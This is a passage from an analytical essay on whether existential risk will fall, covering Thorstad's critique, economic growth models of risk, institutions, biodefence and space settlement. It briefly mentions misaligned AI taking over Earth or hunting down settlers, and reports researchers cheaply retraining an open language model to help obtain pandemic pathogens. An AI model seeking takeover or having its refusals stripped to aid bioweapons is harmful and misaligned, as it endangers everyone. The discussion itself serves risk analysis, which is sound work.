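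This seems right, and it makes a probability like one in a billion hard to justify solely on the grounds that the pattern is unusual. But the model requires a fall in risk that is fast, deep and permanent, which is a small part of the range of possibilities. A drop from 20 to 1 per cent would not be enough, nor would one that lasted only until somebody invented the next terrible weapon. And if large changes in risk are rare, as humanity's long history before nuclear weapons suggests, there is some reason to expect the present level to last.

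People alive in the 41st century could reasonably infer from their own survival that risk had fallen, but that doesn't make it any more likely that people will be alive then.

Another reply is that nobody knows the rate of risk. The *Stern Review*, a British study of the economics of climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent per year, which would give humanity less than 1 chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay criticising Thorstad, objects that this chance is far too low and cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks the yearly figure is at least ten times too high. Suppose we find 0.1 per cent and 0.01 per cent equally credible. We should then average the chances of survival under the two rates, which gives about an 18 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, nearly all of it from the possibility that the lower rate is correct.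 Averaging the rates themselves would give only about 0.4 per cent.

Uncertainty about the level of risk makes a long future much more likely than a single best guess would suggest, but it doesn't by itself make reducing risk today more valuable. In the simple model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv whatever the constant rate is, so it is also worth fv to someone who doesn't know the rate. It is worth more only if they give some probability to worlds where risk is high now and low later. It would be a mistake to multiply the large reduction in risk from a world that is always dangerous by the long future from a world that was never in much danger.

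The essay gives some reasons to think that humanity's long-term survival could be secured. The danger from superintelligence may be mainly a transition risk, and a benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over its competitors might also suppress other existential risks. The essay suggests a 5 or 10 per cent probability that something will secure our survival. When a reader asked why it should be 5 per cent and not 0.5 or 50, the reply was that this was just a subjective judgement.

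### Whether a small probability is enough

The stakes may be high in expectation even if the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad quotes, argues that a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes is enough. To bring the expected value down, a critic would have to show that the most favourable scenario is vanishingly unlikely.

Thorstad's own model supports this. Suppose we are 99 per cent confident that risk will stay at 20 per cent per century for ever, but see a 1 per cent chance that it will fall to one in a million per century after two centuries. If risk does fall, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth about 16,000 centuries. A 1 per cent chance of that is worth 160 centuries, while the other 99 per cent adds only about a tenth of a century. We would value the cut as highly as someone who was certain that risk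 would fall to 0.01 per cent per century.

The conclusion depends heavily on the 1 per cent, however. If we gave the safe future a probability of 1 in 100,000, it would add only 0.16 centuries. We could get back to 160 centuries by imagining a future a thousand times safer, but that future would presumably be less likely. The safest futures dominate the calculation if their probability falls by less than a factor of ten for each tenfold reduction in later risk, but not if it falls by more.

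Thorstad answers that his critics give little new evidence for these "nontrivial probabilities". Anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, he argues, such as a "time of carols" in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols without end. He is willing to give this a probability below 1 in 10^100. Most of the countless strong claims one could make about the distant future must have tiny probabilities, because they contradict each other. He doesn't think it obvious that the right probability for the four claims that make up the time of perils hypothesis is anywhere near 1 per cent, or even near 1 in 10^15.

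Thorstad also objects to making the same move repeatedly. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the best work on existential risk is ten billion times as valuable as the best work on poverty. Giving the time of perils a probability of 1 in 100,000 would remove five of the ten zeros. Doubts about population growth, or about whether morality requires people to maximise expected value, might remove more. He calls this "shedding zeroes", and thinks several such objections could together defeat a position that would survive any one of them.

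Some thinkers also worry about acting on tiny probabilities and would ignore any below a certain threshold. The mathematician Émile Borel put the threshold at one in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton put it at 5 in 10^16. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill reply that the relevant probabilities aren't that small. They suggest at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that a billion dollars of well-directed spending would prevent an existential catastrophe from AI. Thorstad thinks the probability of the best scenarios could fall below even Monton's threshold once we also include doubts about the time of perils and about moral theory.

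Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had used the 1 per cent figure to illustrate how expected value works, for readers who already found a figure like that plausible. He had also allowed for cases in which an equally credible bad scenario cancels out the good one, but he finds the time of carols far less credible than the time of perils. He thought Thorstad had argued as if showing that the hypothesis was inconclusive, or probably false, were enough to dismiss it.

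On that last point Yetter-Chappell seems to be right. In 2022 Thorstad called the hypothesis "probably false", which is compatible with a probability of 10 or 20 per cent, and at 10 per cent the hypothesis could still dominate the calculation. The 2025 argument is better because it gives reasons for a much lower probability. But the comparison with Christmas carols is not very persuasive. Nobody has any reason to expect a time of carols, whereas people have proposed several ways existential risk might fall, and we can examine each of them. Thorstad is more persuasive when he asks for evidence that the fall would be deep enough and would last.

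The most important gap in Thorstad's case is AI. In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage existential risks. He says the questions are too difficult to cover in a paper that size. A commenter on Harris's summary of the paper complained that AGI is the main reason most people believe in the time of perils, so leaving it out amounts to attacking a straw man. Another defended the omission, saying that one paper can't settle everything and that the idea of an aligned AI fixing everything for ever is far from proven, but came to agree that AI deserved more than a footnote.

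Thorstad's doubts about particular ways for risk to fall therefore apply only to ways that don't rely on AI. He thinks the best argument that risk could fall without AI is probably the economic one, that societies spend more on safety as they grow richer.

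## Growing rich enough to pay for safety

The economic argument is modelled on a theory about pollution. Some economists think that a country pollutes more as it industrialises, until its people are rich enough to prefer cleaner air to more goods, and then pollution falls. On a graph of pollution against income, this makes an upside-down U called an environmental Kuznets curve. An existential risk Kuznets curve would have the same shape, with the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe in place of pollution.

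Risk would eventually fall because, as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Economists use a number, γ, to measure how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves what one more dollar is worth to them, and if γ is 2, it cuts it to a quarter. Suppose γ is 2, and measure consumption in multiples of the level at which life is only just worth living. A person at 5 times that level would value a year of life at 4 times their yearly consumption, and a person at 50 times that level would value it at 49 times theirs. The richer person should therefore give up a much larger share of their income to avoid the same risk of death. If γ is below 1, the value of a year of life as a multiple of consumption levels off, however rich people get.

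### Aschenbrenner's model

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, applied this idea to a whole economy. Some people produce consumption goods and others produce safety, which means anything that makes a catastrophe less likely, such as laboratory safeguards or treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. Their output is

C = A^α · L_c

H = B^α · L_h

C is total consumption, L_c is the number of workers producing it, and A is the stock of ideas they can use. H, L_h and B are the same things for safety, and α measures how much ideas add to output. Scientists can work on adding to A or to B. The yearly risk of an existential catastrophe is then

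δₜ = δ · C^ε · H^(−β)

where δ without the subscript is a constant that sets the general level of risk. One per cent more consumption raises the risk by about ε per cent, and one per cent more safety lowers it by about β per cent.

If consumption and safety both double, risk changes by a factor of 2^(ε−β). So when ε is smaller than β, growth makes the world safer even if people never devote a larger share of their effort to safety. When ε is larger, they have to keep moving workers and scientists into safety to stop risk from rising. For example, if ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3, safety output must grow about 2.5-fold each time consumption doubles to keep risk constant.

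Aschenbrenner compared a society that always spends the same share on safety with one that chooses the best policy by its own lights, though it cares less about the future than about the present:

| | Fixed share for safety | Best policy, γ below 1 | Best policy, γ above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ε below β | Risk falls to zero | Risk falls to zero | Risk falls to zero |
| ε moderately above β | Risk grows without limit | Risk levels off above zero, so catastrophe is certain eventually | Risk falls to zero |
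| ε far above β | Risk grows without limit | Catastrophe is certain | Catastrophe is certain |

Wherever risk falls to zero in this table, it falls exponentially, which is fast enough to keep the total over all time finite. "Far above" means (ε − β)/β is greater than αλ/(1 − φ), where λ measures how much extra scientists speed up research and φ measures how much existing ideas help people find new ones. Together with α, they determine how much output per person grows in the long run for each 1 per cent of population growth. If the inequality holds, a growing economy creates danger faster than safety research can remove it, even when nearly everyone works on safety.

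Aschenbrenner thinks we probably live in the middle row. Over the past century, both the share of effort that goes into safety and the risk seem to have risen, which couldn't happen if ε were below β. Most estimates of γ are above 1. But he found the bottom row "surprisingly possible". Economists' estimates of αλ/(1 − φ) range from 0.5 to 2, and at 0.5 the world is doomed if, for example, ε is 0.75 and β is 0.45.

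Even in the favourable cell of the middle row, survival is possible but may not be likely. In a draft of the paper, Aschenbrenner (2019) simulated this case with a risk of 0.1 per cent per year today. Risk rose for centuries before it fell, and humanity's chance of surviving from now on was 19.3 per cent. He also warned that the curve is hard to test against data because it takes so long to turn. Anyone looking at a few hundred years on either side of the present would see only rising risk.

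### Getting through the danger faster

Aschenbrenner concluded that slowing growth would be the riskier choice, even though growth raises risk before lowering it. When he doubled population growth from 1 to 2 per cent for 30 years, which permanently enlarged the simulated economy, the chance of survival rose to 20.8 per cent. A temporary boom, with forty years of faster population growth followed by forty years of none, lowered the chance of survival by 0.17 percentage points, because people faced extra danger without becoming permanently richer any sooner.

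*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives a simpler argument for speed. Suppose existing technology carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe per year until some advance makes the world safe. If the advance takes 20 years, the chance of a catastrophe before then is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 per cent. If it takes 10 years, the chance is 9.6 per cent.

The same reasoning works when risk varies along the way. Let A now stand for the overall level of technology, δ(A) for the yearly risk at that level, and Ȧ for how fast technology advances. Cumulative risk is

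X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

and the chance of survival is e^(−X). The integral adds up the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the time spent there. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at every level, so it halves X. People living through the change would see risk climbing faster than before and might well conclude that growth was killing them, but they would also leave each dangerous level sooner.

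Stopping growth is eventually fatal in this model, because the world then faces the same positive risk every year forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that sends the world back to 1924. The yearly risk would probably fall, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

If X is infinite, long-run survival is impossible with or without a temporary burst of speed. Speed can even shorten the time humanity has left. If risk were rising towards a permanent 1 per cent per year, a civilisation that stopped at 0.1 per cent would last about 1,000 years on average, while one that quickly reached 1 per cent would last about 100. So the case for speed depends on a separate reason to believe that risk will eventually fall.

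The reason is again that richer people will pay more for safety. In the 2024 model, A is the most that society could consume, and x is the fraction it actually consumes. It gives up the rest for safety, either by spending on protection or by banning risky ways of producing things. The yearly risk is δ̄ · A^α · x^β, where δ̄ is a constant, α now measures how strongly technology raises risk, and β now measures how strongly sacrifices lower it. At first society gives up nothing, and risk rises with technology. Later it gives up more and more, although consumption still grows. If γ is greater than 1, risk falls exponentially and survival is possible. If γ is exactly 1, risk falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years, which is too slow.

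In their illustrative simulation, risk is about 0.1 per cent per year today, peaks at nearly 0.2 per cent some 25 years from now, and then declines slowly. Humanity has a 65 per cent chance of surviving. By their formulas, the risk over the next hundred years is about 14 per cent, close to Ord's one in six, and would take almost 700 years to fall to 1 per cent per century. In Thorstad's version of the time of perils, the danger ends much faster.

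In this simulation, jumping forward by ten years of technological progress raises the chance of survival by only 0.7 percentage points. Cutting the yearly risk by a tenth throughout, with the same growth, would raise it by about 3 points.

### When each invention carries a risk

The argument for speed applies to state risk, which builds up over time, but not to transition risk, which comes from the change itself. Suppose people make 20 inventions, each with a 1 per cent chance of destroying civilisation. The total risk is 18 per cent whether they take 20 years or 10. They can lower it by never making some of the inventions.

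This assumes that an invention is equally dangerous however quickly the others follow. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also let the yearly risk vary with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ and halves the time. If ζ is 1, these effects cancel out. If ζ is 2, the example becomes 10 years at a yearly risk of 4 per cent, and the total risk rises from 18 to about 34 per cent. If ζ is one half, the total risk falls from 18 to about 13 per cent. For AI, ζ would probably be above 1 if developers need experience with one system before they can safely build the next.

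Safety policy also strengthens the case for speed here, because a society facing more danger at once would protect itself more. Once society is already making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers transition risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula exaggerates this effect, because it treats a given sacrifice as protecting against every experiment under way. That assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not for safety equipment, which each extra laboratory needs for itself.

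In the newest version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make a more qualified claim about speed, writing that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high", and that slower growth sacrifices both consumption and safety. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate can be finite if transition risk rises more than in proportion to speed, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. Growth can therefore be too fast as well as too slow, and the result doesn't establish whether the world is now growing faster or slower than the safest rate. This uncertainty matters most for superintelligence, where much of the danger may lie in the transition.

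### Does consumption cause the danger?

Consumption raises risk in Aschenbrenner's original formula. Thorstad argues that this fits climate change, where burning fuel to produce goods does the damage, but not AI or engineered pandemics, which most pessimists worry about far more. Those dangers grow with technical knowledge, and a fairly poor society could still know how to make a lethal virus. We also can't simply replace consumption with technology in the formula and expect the proofs to work, because technology is an input to production and the safety sector uses it too.

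The 2024 model largely avoids this problem, because technology raises risk directly in it, even if consumption doesn't grow. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in a footnote that they believe the new model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. But it works only if β is greater than α, which means that society could always lower risk by holding consumption steady and spending all further gains on safety. With α at 1 and β at 2, for example, doubling technology doubles the risk if people consume the same fraction as before, but halves it if they consume the same amount. If β were no greater than α, society could avoid a catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards zero.

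Thorstad asked in a forum comment how anyone can justify expecting risk to fall if technology drives risk and is advancing rapidly. In the model, risk can fall because safety is assumed to remain affordable for every future technology, including ones nobody has thought of. An invention like the easily made nuclear bomb Bostrom imagined could make that assumption false, if no affordable amount of policing would be enough.

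Thorstad's other technical worry is that work on safety can itself be dangerous. With current technology, people can stockpile food in case an asteroid hits, but full protection would require the ability to deflect large asteroids. Anyone with that ability could also steer one towards the Earth, and Thorstad expects people would use the technology for mining and war. He cites Ord as thinking that deflection research would be a bad idea. Asteroids are a very small part of the total risk, but the problem is more serious in biology, where some researchers make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them.

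The newer paper deals with this only in part. In its model, A represents the whole state of technology, including both dangerous and protective features, so it already accounts for the harm from a badly chosen safety project. But society can't choose which technologies to develop. It only moves along a given path at a certain speed, and the result applies to speeding up everything on that path equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say explicitly that risk needn't fall if a subsidy creates a risky technology that nobody would otherwise have invented, or brings one forward without the protective technologies. Their argument therefore gives little support to speeding up AI while biosecurity and alignment research continue at their old pace.

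### Who would pay?

Both models assume that society chooses the best policy for itself. Thorstad doubts this because safety is a global public good. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid, so each country would rather leave the cost to others. Short election cycles and cognitive biases add to the problem. Aschenbrenner had conceded the point about public goods in his draft, but thought the best policy might be a rough guide to what institutions would aim for over centuries.

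The 2024 simulation can show how much this matters, although Trammell and Aschenbrenner didn't use it this way. If 20 equal countries replace their single planner, and each bears its own sacrifices in full but gets a twentieth of the benefit, the same equations have risk peaking about a century later, at roughly 1.6 per cent per year. Humanity's chance of survival drops from 65 per cent to about 2 per cent. Faster growth still helps a little, and risk still falls eventually, but humanity almost certainly doesn't survive that long. The economic route seems to need a good deal of international cooperation as well as wealth.

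Some evidence suggests that real policy is far from the best available. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion, spent effectively over a decade, would lower the risk of catastrophe in that decade from 1.85 per cent to 1.75 per cent or less. That would remove over 5 per cent of the risk for less than a thousandth of world consumption. If safety is anywhere near that cheap, the planner in the model would already be buying a lot of it. Ord estimates that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly a millionth of consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates the sacrifice, since it leaves out what people forgo because of regulation.

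Spending too little on safety doesn't by itself make faster growth dangerous, provided that societies spend more as they get richer. But faster growth can become dangerous if safety improves at a pace that doesn't depend on growth. In an example from the paper, the yearly risk is technology multiplied by a policy factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is finite and humanity may survive. If it grows as (1 + t)², the yearly risk stays constant and a catastrophe is eventually certain. This fairly describes the worry that regulators and alignment researchers can't work faster just because the economy grows faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that slowing down would lower risk if a policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth.

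Rivalry could cause such a failure. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, one commenter pointed out that fear of conquest can make countries spend on dangerous technology no matter how much they consume. A country that expects to lose a war may rationally accept a risk to the whole world, and getting richer gives it more to spend on the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that the danger from AGI depends on market structure and institutions, because these affect how developers divide their resources between speed and safety.

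*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world in which nobody does anything to reduce the risk from advanced AI. In one version, the yearly risk of extinction rises with the logarithm of consumption, so it rises faster when growth is faster and never falls. But if the risk is capped, a planner would accept very little of it in return for growth, however fast, provided that extra consumption loses its value quickly enough. This supports the premise that rich people should strongly want safety. Whether they get it depends on who controls the technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't regard growth as a substitute for regulation. In their model, growth lowers risk largely by making regulation strict sooner.

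## Better institutions, protective technology and settling space

Wealth makes people safer only if they choose to spend it on safety and there is something effective to buy. Some authors therefore rely on people becoming wiser, on protective technology, or on settlements beyond Earth. Like economic growth, these are kinds of organic stabilisation, in which many people and institutions reduce risk through their ordinary work, without any single decisive step.

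### Growing wiser

Sagan thought, like Ord, that humanity's power had outrun its wisdom, and that humanity would destroy itself if this continued. Ord says more about what wisdom would involve. He treats humanity as a single agent that is still very young and could grow up by acquiring civilisational virtues, such as prudence, patience, compassion, fairness and unity. A group can have a virtue that most of its members lack. For example, a country with a well-funded pension scheme saves for old age even if few of its citizens would on their own.

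Thorstad objects that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why we should expect humanity to become much wiser, or how greater wisdom would lower risk quickly. Bostrom once suggested that an optimist could expect people this century to become less prejudiced and more used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad thinks such trends are far too modest to end the time of perils.

Thorstad examines two of Ord's virtues in detail. Unity would help because a government that looks after only its own citizens ignores most of the harm from a global catastrophe. Uniting the world would multiply the number of people a government cares about by 20 if it now governs 5 per cent of the world's population, and by less than seven if it governs more than 15 per cent. He concludes that unity could make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to those in charge, which is orders of magnitude less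 than the time of perils hypothesis requires.

Only China and India have at least 5 per cent of the world's people, though Thorstad says that many countries do. The factor would be about 24 for the United States and over 100 for Britain. These larger factors don't help the argument from unity much, because caring twenty times as much about a danger may reduce it by less than a factor of twenty. If risk is inversely proportional to spending on safety, and a government spends until another dollar is no longer worth it, a stake twenty times larger cuts the risk only by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20.

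A defender can reply that unity would also remove some dangers, because countries race to build dangerous weapons out of fear of each other, and a united world would have nobody to race against. Some safety measures also work either completely or not at all, so a moderately larger stake could be enough to make them worth buying. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model, humanity is far more likely to survive under a single planner than under 20 separate countries. But growing wealth eventually drives risk towards zero in the model, and unity only makes this happen sooner.

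The other virtue is patience. Governments neglect future people partly because elections come every few years and future people can't vote. Reformers have proposed citizens' assemblies to represent future generations, and some governments have appointed commissioners to protect them, as Wales did in 2016. Thorstad accepts that such reforms have made governments take climate change more seriously, but doubts that they could lead impatient people to make great sacrifices for the distant future. He expects voters to reject any government much more patient than they are.

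Voters sometimes limit their own power, for instance by leaving interest rates to an independent central bank. They may also need little patience to act while the danger is high, because a one-in-six risk this century threatens them and their children. But self-interest becomes a weaker motive as the risk falls. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per century is about one in a million per year. American agencies value preventing one death at a little over $10 million, so eliminating that risk would be worth only about $10 a year to each American. For people to reduce the risk much further, they would have to care about later generations for those generations' own sake.

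The best evidence for this route is what institutions have already achieved. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) describes how the world dealt with CFCs. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs. These removed the obvious danger but damaged the ozone layer, which customers couldn't see. Once scientists had discovered the damage, governments agreed the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, the first treaties that every member of the United Nations ratified. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier, and supported the move away from CFCs partly because it expected to sell those substitutes.

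Nielsen also points out that violence between individuals has fallen over the past four centuries, even as technology gave individuals more power. He thinks cooperation, empathy and better institutions may explain this. But a fall in average violence is less reassuring if one person can do enormous damage. If one person in ten million would kill everyone given the chance, that is about 800 people worldwide. Cutting that share tenfold would still leave 80, and one of them with the right weapon would be enough. Nielsen wonders whether genetic or technological changes could make people as unlikely to build such a weapon as a worker ant is to kill its queen, though he suspects this might be worse than the problem.

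### Technology that protects

Protective technology could help even if people remain as they are. *The discount rate is not zero*, a forum post on how much weight to give the distant future, called it unrealistic to expect the rate of catastrophe to fall to zero. The researcher Carl Shulman (2022), in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'*, replied that the rate will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, and gave seven reasons. The table shows which danger each would address and what it would leave unaddressed.

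| Shulman's reason | Danger it addresses | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wealth and technology make people immune to natural disasters | Asteroids, supervolcanoes and the like | Everything people do to each other |
| Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation are everywhere | Natural and engineered pathogens | Weapons that aren't biological |
| Neutral countries can withstand nuclear winter | Famine after smoke from burning cities blocks the sun | Deaths in the countries at war |
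| Cheap local production shortens supply chains | A breakdown of trade from which industry can't recover | Weapons that people can also make locally |
| People settle space | Disasters confined to one place | Disasters that can spread between worlds |
| Aligned AI blocks misaligned AI | Takeover by misaligned AI | Anything that goes wrong before aligned AI is in place |
| Advanced technology keeps policies stable, for example through AI that enforces treaties | War with weapons of mass destruction | Bad policies, which may also become permanent |

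Shulman thinks humanity is more than 50 per cent likely to reach a robust state of this kind. If he is right, the possibility of failure cuts the expected length of the future by less than half, which is a small loss when that future could last billions of years.

The list is broad but very brief, and it leaves out how the same technologies might help attackers. A workshop that could make almost anything from local materials would help a region recover from a disaster, but it could also make weapons, and governments could no longer control weapons by watching a few factories. The list also depends heavily on aligned AI. Ord estimates a 1 in 10 risk from unaligned AI this century, which would remain even if every other danger were removed.

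People have worked out defences against pathogens in more detail than defences against any other danger. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium carry out about 80 per cent of DNA synthesis. They compare each order with a database of regulated pathogens, check the customer, and refuse orders that too closely resemble something dangerous. Nielsen says this screening is easy to evade. It will also become less useful if people learn to design viruses that don't resemble any known one, or to build their own synthesis machines.

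Further layers would protect people after a pathogen had escaped. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, compares this to fire safety. People rely on safer materials, alarms, building codes and fire brigades instead of trying to invent a match that can't burn a house down. In 2014 the United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety, about 3,000 times Ord's estimate of what the world spent specifically on existential risk in 2020. Securing buildings against pathogens might be affordable too. Space in a high-containment laboratory costs roughly $1,000 per square foot, which is within a small multiple of San Francisco property prices. Nielsen credits this comparison to Shulman. He doesn't want everyone to live in a laboratory, but he thinks people could secure most buildings if biological disasters became bad enough.

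Hannu Rajaniemi, who runs a biosecurity company, has a more speculative idea. People would wear devices that detect nearby pathogens and adjust the wearer's immune system in response. This might end infectious disease, but Nielsen warns that an attacker who took over the devices could use them to harm everyone wearing one.

Nielsen's more general proposal is to increase "the supply of safety". Markets supply safety well when customers notice a danger quickly and can blame someone for it. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen about 50-fold over the past fifty years, because crashes are terrible for airlines. Markets do much worse when harm takes decades to appear or falls on third parties, as with asbestos and carbon emissions. They undersupply most protection against existential catastrophe for the same reasons, so someone other than the customer has to arrange and pay for it.

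AI companies have good commercial reasons to make their products refuse dangerous requests, but these safeguards are fragile. Nielsen cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available language model to be far more helpful in obtaining pandemic pathogens. Nielsen also argues that anyone who understands biology well enough to do good with it can usually do harm too. He therefore wants to make the world outside the AI system safe, which he says is slower, more expensive and less profitable than building safeguards into the AI. He admits that nobody has a convincing programme for this yet.

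*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reaches a similar conclusion from a very different view of AI. It predicts that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and considers the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. Its main example is phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into giving away a password. An AI model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a criminal's, but email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the attack whoever wrote the message. Against bioterrorism, the essay similarly recommends mainly screening orders for dangerous materials.

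The essay calls this approach resilience, meaning the capacity of a system to deal with harm. It divides the measures into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the capacity to respond, for example through research, transparency rules and more technical expertise in government;
- setting up early-warning systems, defences against known risks and protections for whistleblowers;
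- spreading AI widely, for example by releasing models openly and encouraging competition, so that defenders have good tools and no single failure affects everyone.

The essay acknowledges that the last group of measures might make a superintelligence harder to control. It still cautiously recommends them, and says governments should be ready to change course. Someone who thinks superintelligence is likely can accept most of the measures in the first three groups but has good reason to reject the last group.

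### When attack is easier than defence

In some fields, giving attackers and defenders the same tools helps defenders more. In computer security, a company can use AI to search its own software for flaws and fix them before anyone else finds them. Biology is less favourable to defenders because people can't be protected as quickly as software can be updated. A vaccine must be designed, tested, manufactured and given to billions of people. Nielsen mentions a case in which researchers accidentally made mousepox far deadlier, and later work produced a virus that killed even vaccinated mice.

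Defences also have to work nearly every time. Suppose people make 100 serious attempts in a century to end civilisation with a pathogen, and defences have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63 per cent. To keep the risk over the century down to 1 in 10,000, the defences could miss only about one attempt in a million. Three layers that each miss 1 in 100 would be enough if they failed independently. But a pathogen unlike any known one might get past both DNA screening and environmental detectors for the same reason, in which case those two layers would protect people little better than one.

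People who work on defence can also cause harm. Esvelt has criticised researchers who looked for animal viruses that could start pandemics and published the viruses' genomes in order of threat. In 2001, letters containing anthrax sent to American media and political offices killed five people. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence researcher who had helped with the investigation.

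Nielsen would call Bostrom's easily made nuclear bomb a "recipe for ruin", meaning a simple, cheap way for a small group to do catastrophic damage. He calls a recipe dominant if it is extremely hard to defend against, no matter what other technology exists. An easy way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface would be an example, though he thinks this is implausible. He worries more about tiny machines that copy themselves and consume the environment. Early microbes did something similar when they filled the atmosphere with oxygen.

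Neither better defences nor resilience can solve the problem of a dominant recipe. A society can recover from a shock only if enough of it survives. Nielsen accepts that the only protection may be to prevent people from developing the recipe, which would require some control over research or very extensive monitoring. So Shulman's optimism about technology depends partly on there being no such recipe, or on nobody finding it before the world can prevent its use.

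An attack has to reach everyone to cause extinction, which gives defenders an advantage. A few hundred people in a sealed refuge could survive a pandemic that killed everyone outside, though rebuilding might be very hard. Settlements on other worlds could serve the same purpose.

### Settling space

Sagan thought that every civilisation that survives must become spacefaring, simply to stay alive. If p is the chance that something destroys a given world in a century, and worlds fail independently, the chance that all n of them are destroyed is pⁿ. But some disasters might destroy every world at once. If c is the chance of one of those, the total risk is

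c + (1 − c)pⁿ

With two independent worlds, the natural risk that Ord estimates at 1 in 10,000 per century would fall to about 1 in 100 million, and people from one world could resettle the other. But adding settlements cannot reduce the total risk below c, the risk common to all of them. If c were 10 per cent, a thousand settlements would still leave a risk of 10 per cent.

Thorstad argues that settling space would do little to reduce most of today's existential risk. Settlements would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord attributes most of his one-in-six estimate of existential risk over the next century to dangers that people create. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine an AI that has taken over the Earth but can't deal with "a few stubborn Martian colonists", or terrorists who can kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen but can't get it to another planet. Ord also thinks that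 unaligned AGI would probably affect every planet if it affected one, and concludes that settling space can't eliminate existential risk.

Distance would help more if people spread to other stars. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, whom Thorstad cites, notes that if nothing can travel faster than light, a civilisation spread over many light years might have years to prepare for an approaching disaster. Thorstad replies that spreading that far is many millennia away, whereas the danger is supposed to end within a few centuries.

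*Space settlement and the time of perils*, a forum essay criticising Thorstad, suggests that settlements within the solar system might be enough to give humanity a long future if some of them cut off contact. A misaligned AI could send harmful software or persuasive messages at the speed of light, but these could only harm settlements that received them. Some groups might leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and refuse all communication. Only a few such settlements would have to survive.

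Commenters on the essay pointed out that an AI wouldn't need a receiver, because it could send a machine. A present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. Settlements there would also be much easier to destroy than cities on Earth, since people couldn't live outside them. The author replied that an AI would need rather strange motives to hunt down hermits, and that a settlement could see an attack coming from far away. But an AI that would kill everyone on Earth for their resources might want the resources of other worlds too.

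The essay also imagines settlers surviving for a long time in Neolithic conditions, after giving up modern technology or losing it in a disaster. This could happen on a planet like Earth, but on Mars, people who forgot how to make oxygen would die within days. Any settlement in the solar system would need an industrial base at least as advanced as ours, and would depend on supplies from Earth until it had one. *Space as a Window*, an essay by a blogger, argues that we should assume people can't live independently in space until somebody shows that they can.

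A settlement could be useful before it was fully independent. One commenter said it would only have to outlast a nuclear winter or a pandemic and then send people back to Earth. A bunker on Earth could serve much the same purpose for far less money, although a world war would be more likely to reach it.

### Would expansion make things worse?

The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks settling space would increase existential risk, and in *Dark Skies* (2020) he argues that humanity should give up the idea for at least several centuries. According to *Not so dark skies*, a critical article in The Space Review by a supporter of settlement, he identifies six threats. Settlers and Earth might go to war, and one side might steer asteroids at the other. Military tension could weaken arms treaties on Earth, or lead frightened people to accept a totalitarian world government. Settlers might gradually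 become a different species that cared little about people on Earth. And with more groups inventing things in more places, somebody would be more likely to create an unforeseen danger.

The Space Review's main reply is that asteroids make bad weapons. People can save the Earth from one by changing its arrival time by only a few minutes, but to hit the Earth with one they have to predict its path very precisely, often years ahead, while anyone tracking asteroids can see what they are doing. Nuclear weapons are easier to aim and to hide. If asteroids aren't much of a threat, people on Earth also have less reason to abandon their treaties or accept a tyrant. The article adds that the totalitarian states of the twentieth century didn't face clearly greater foreign threats than countries that stayed free.

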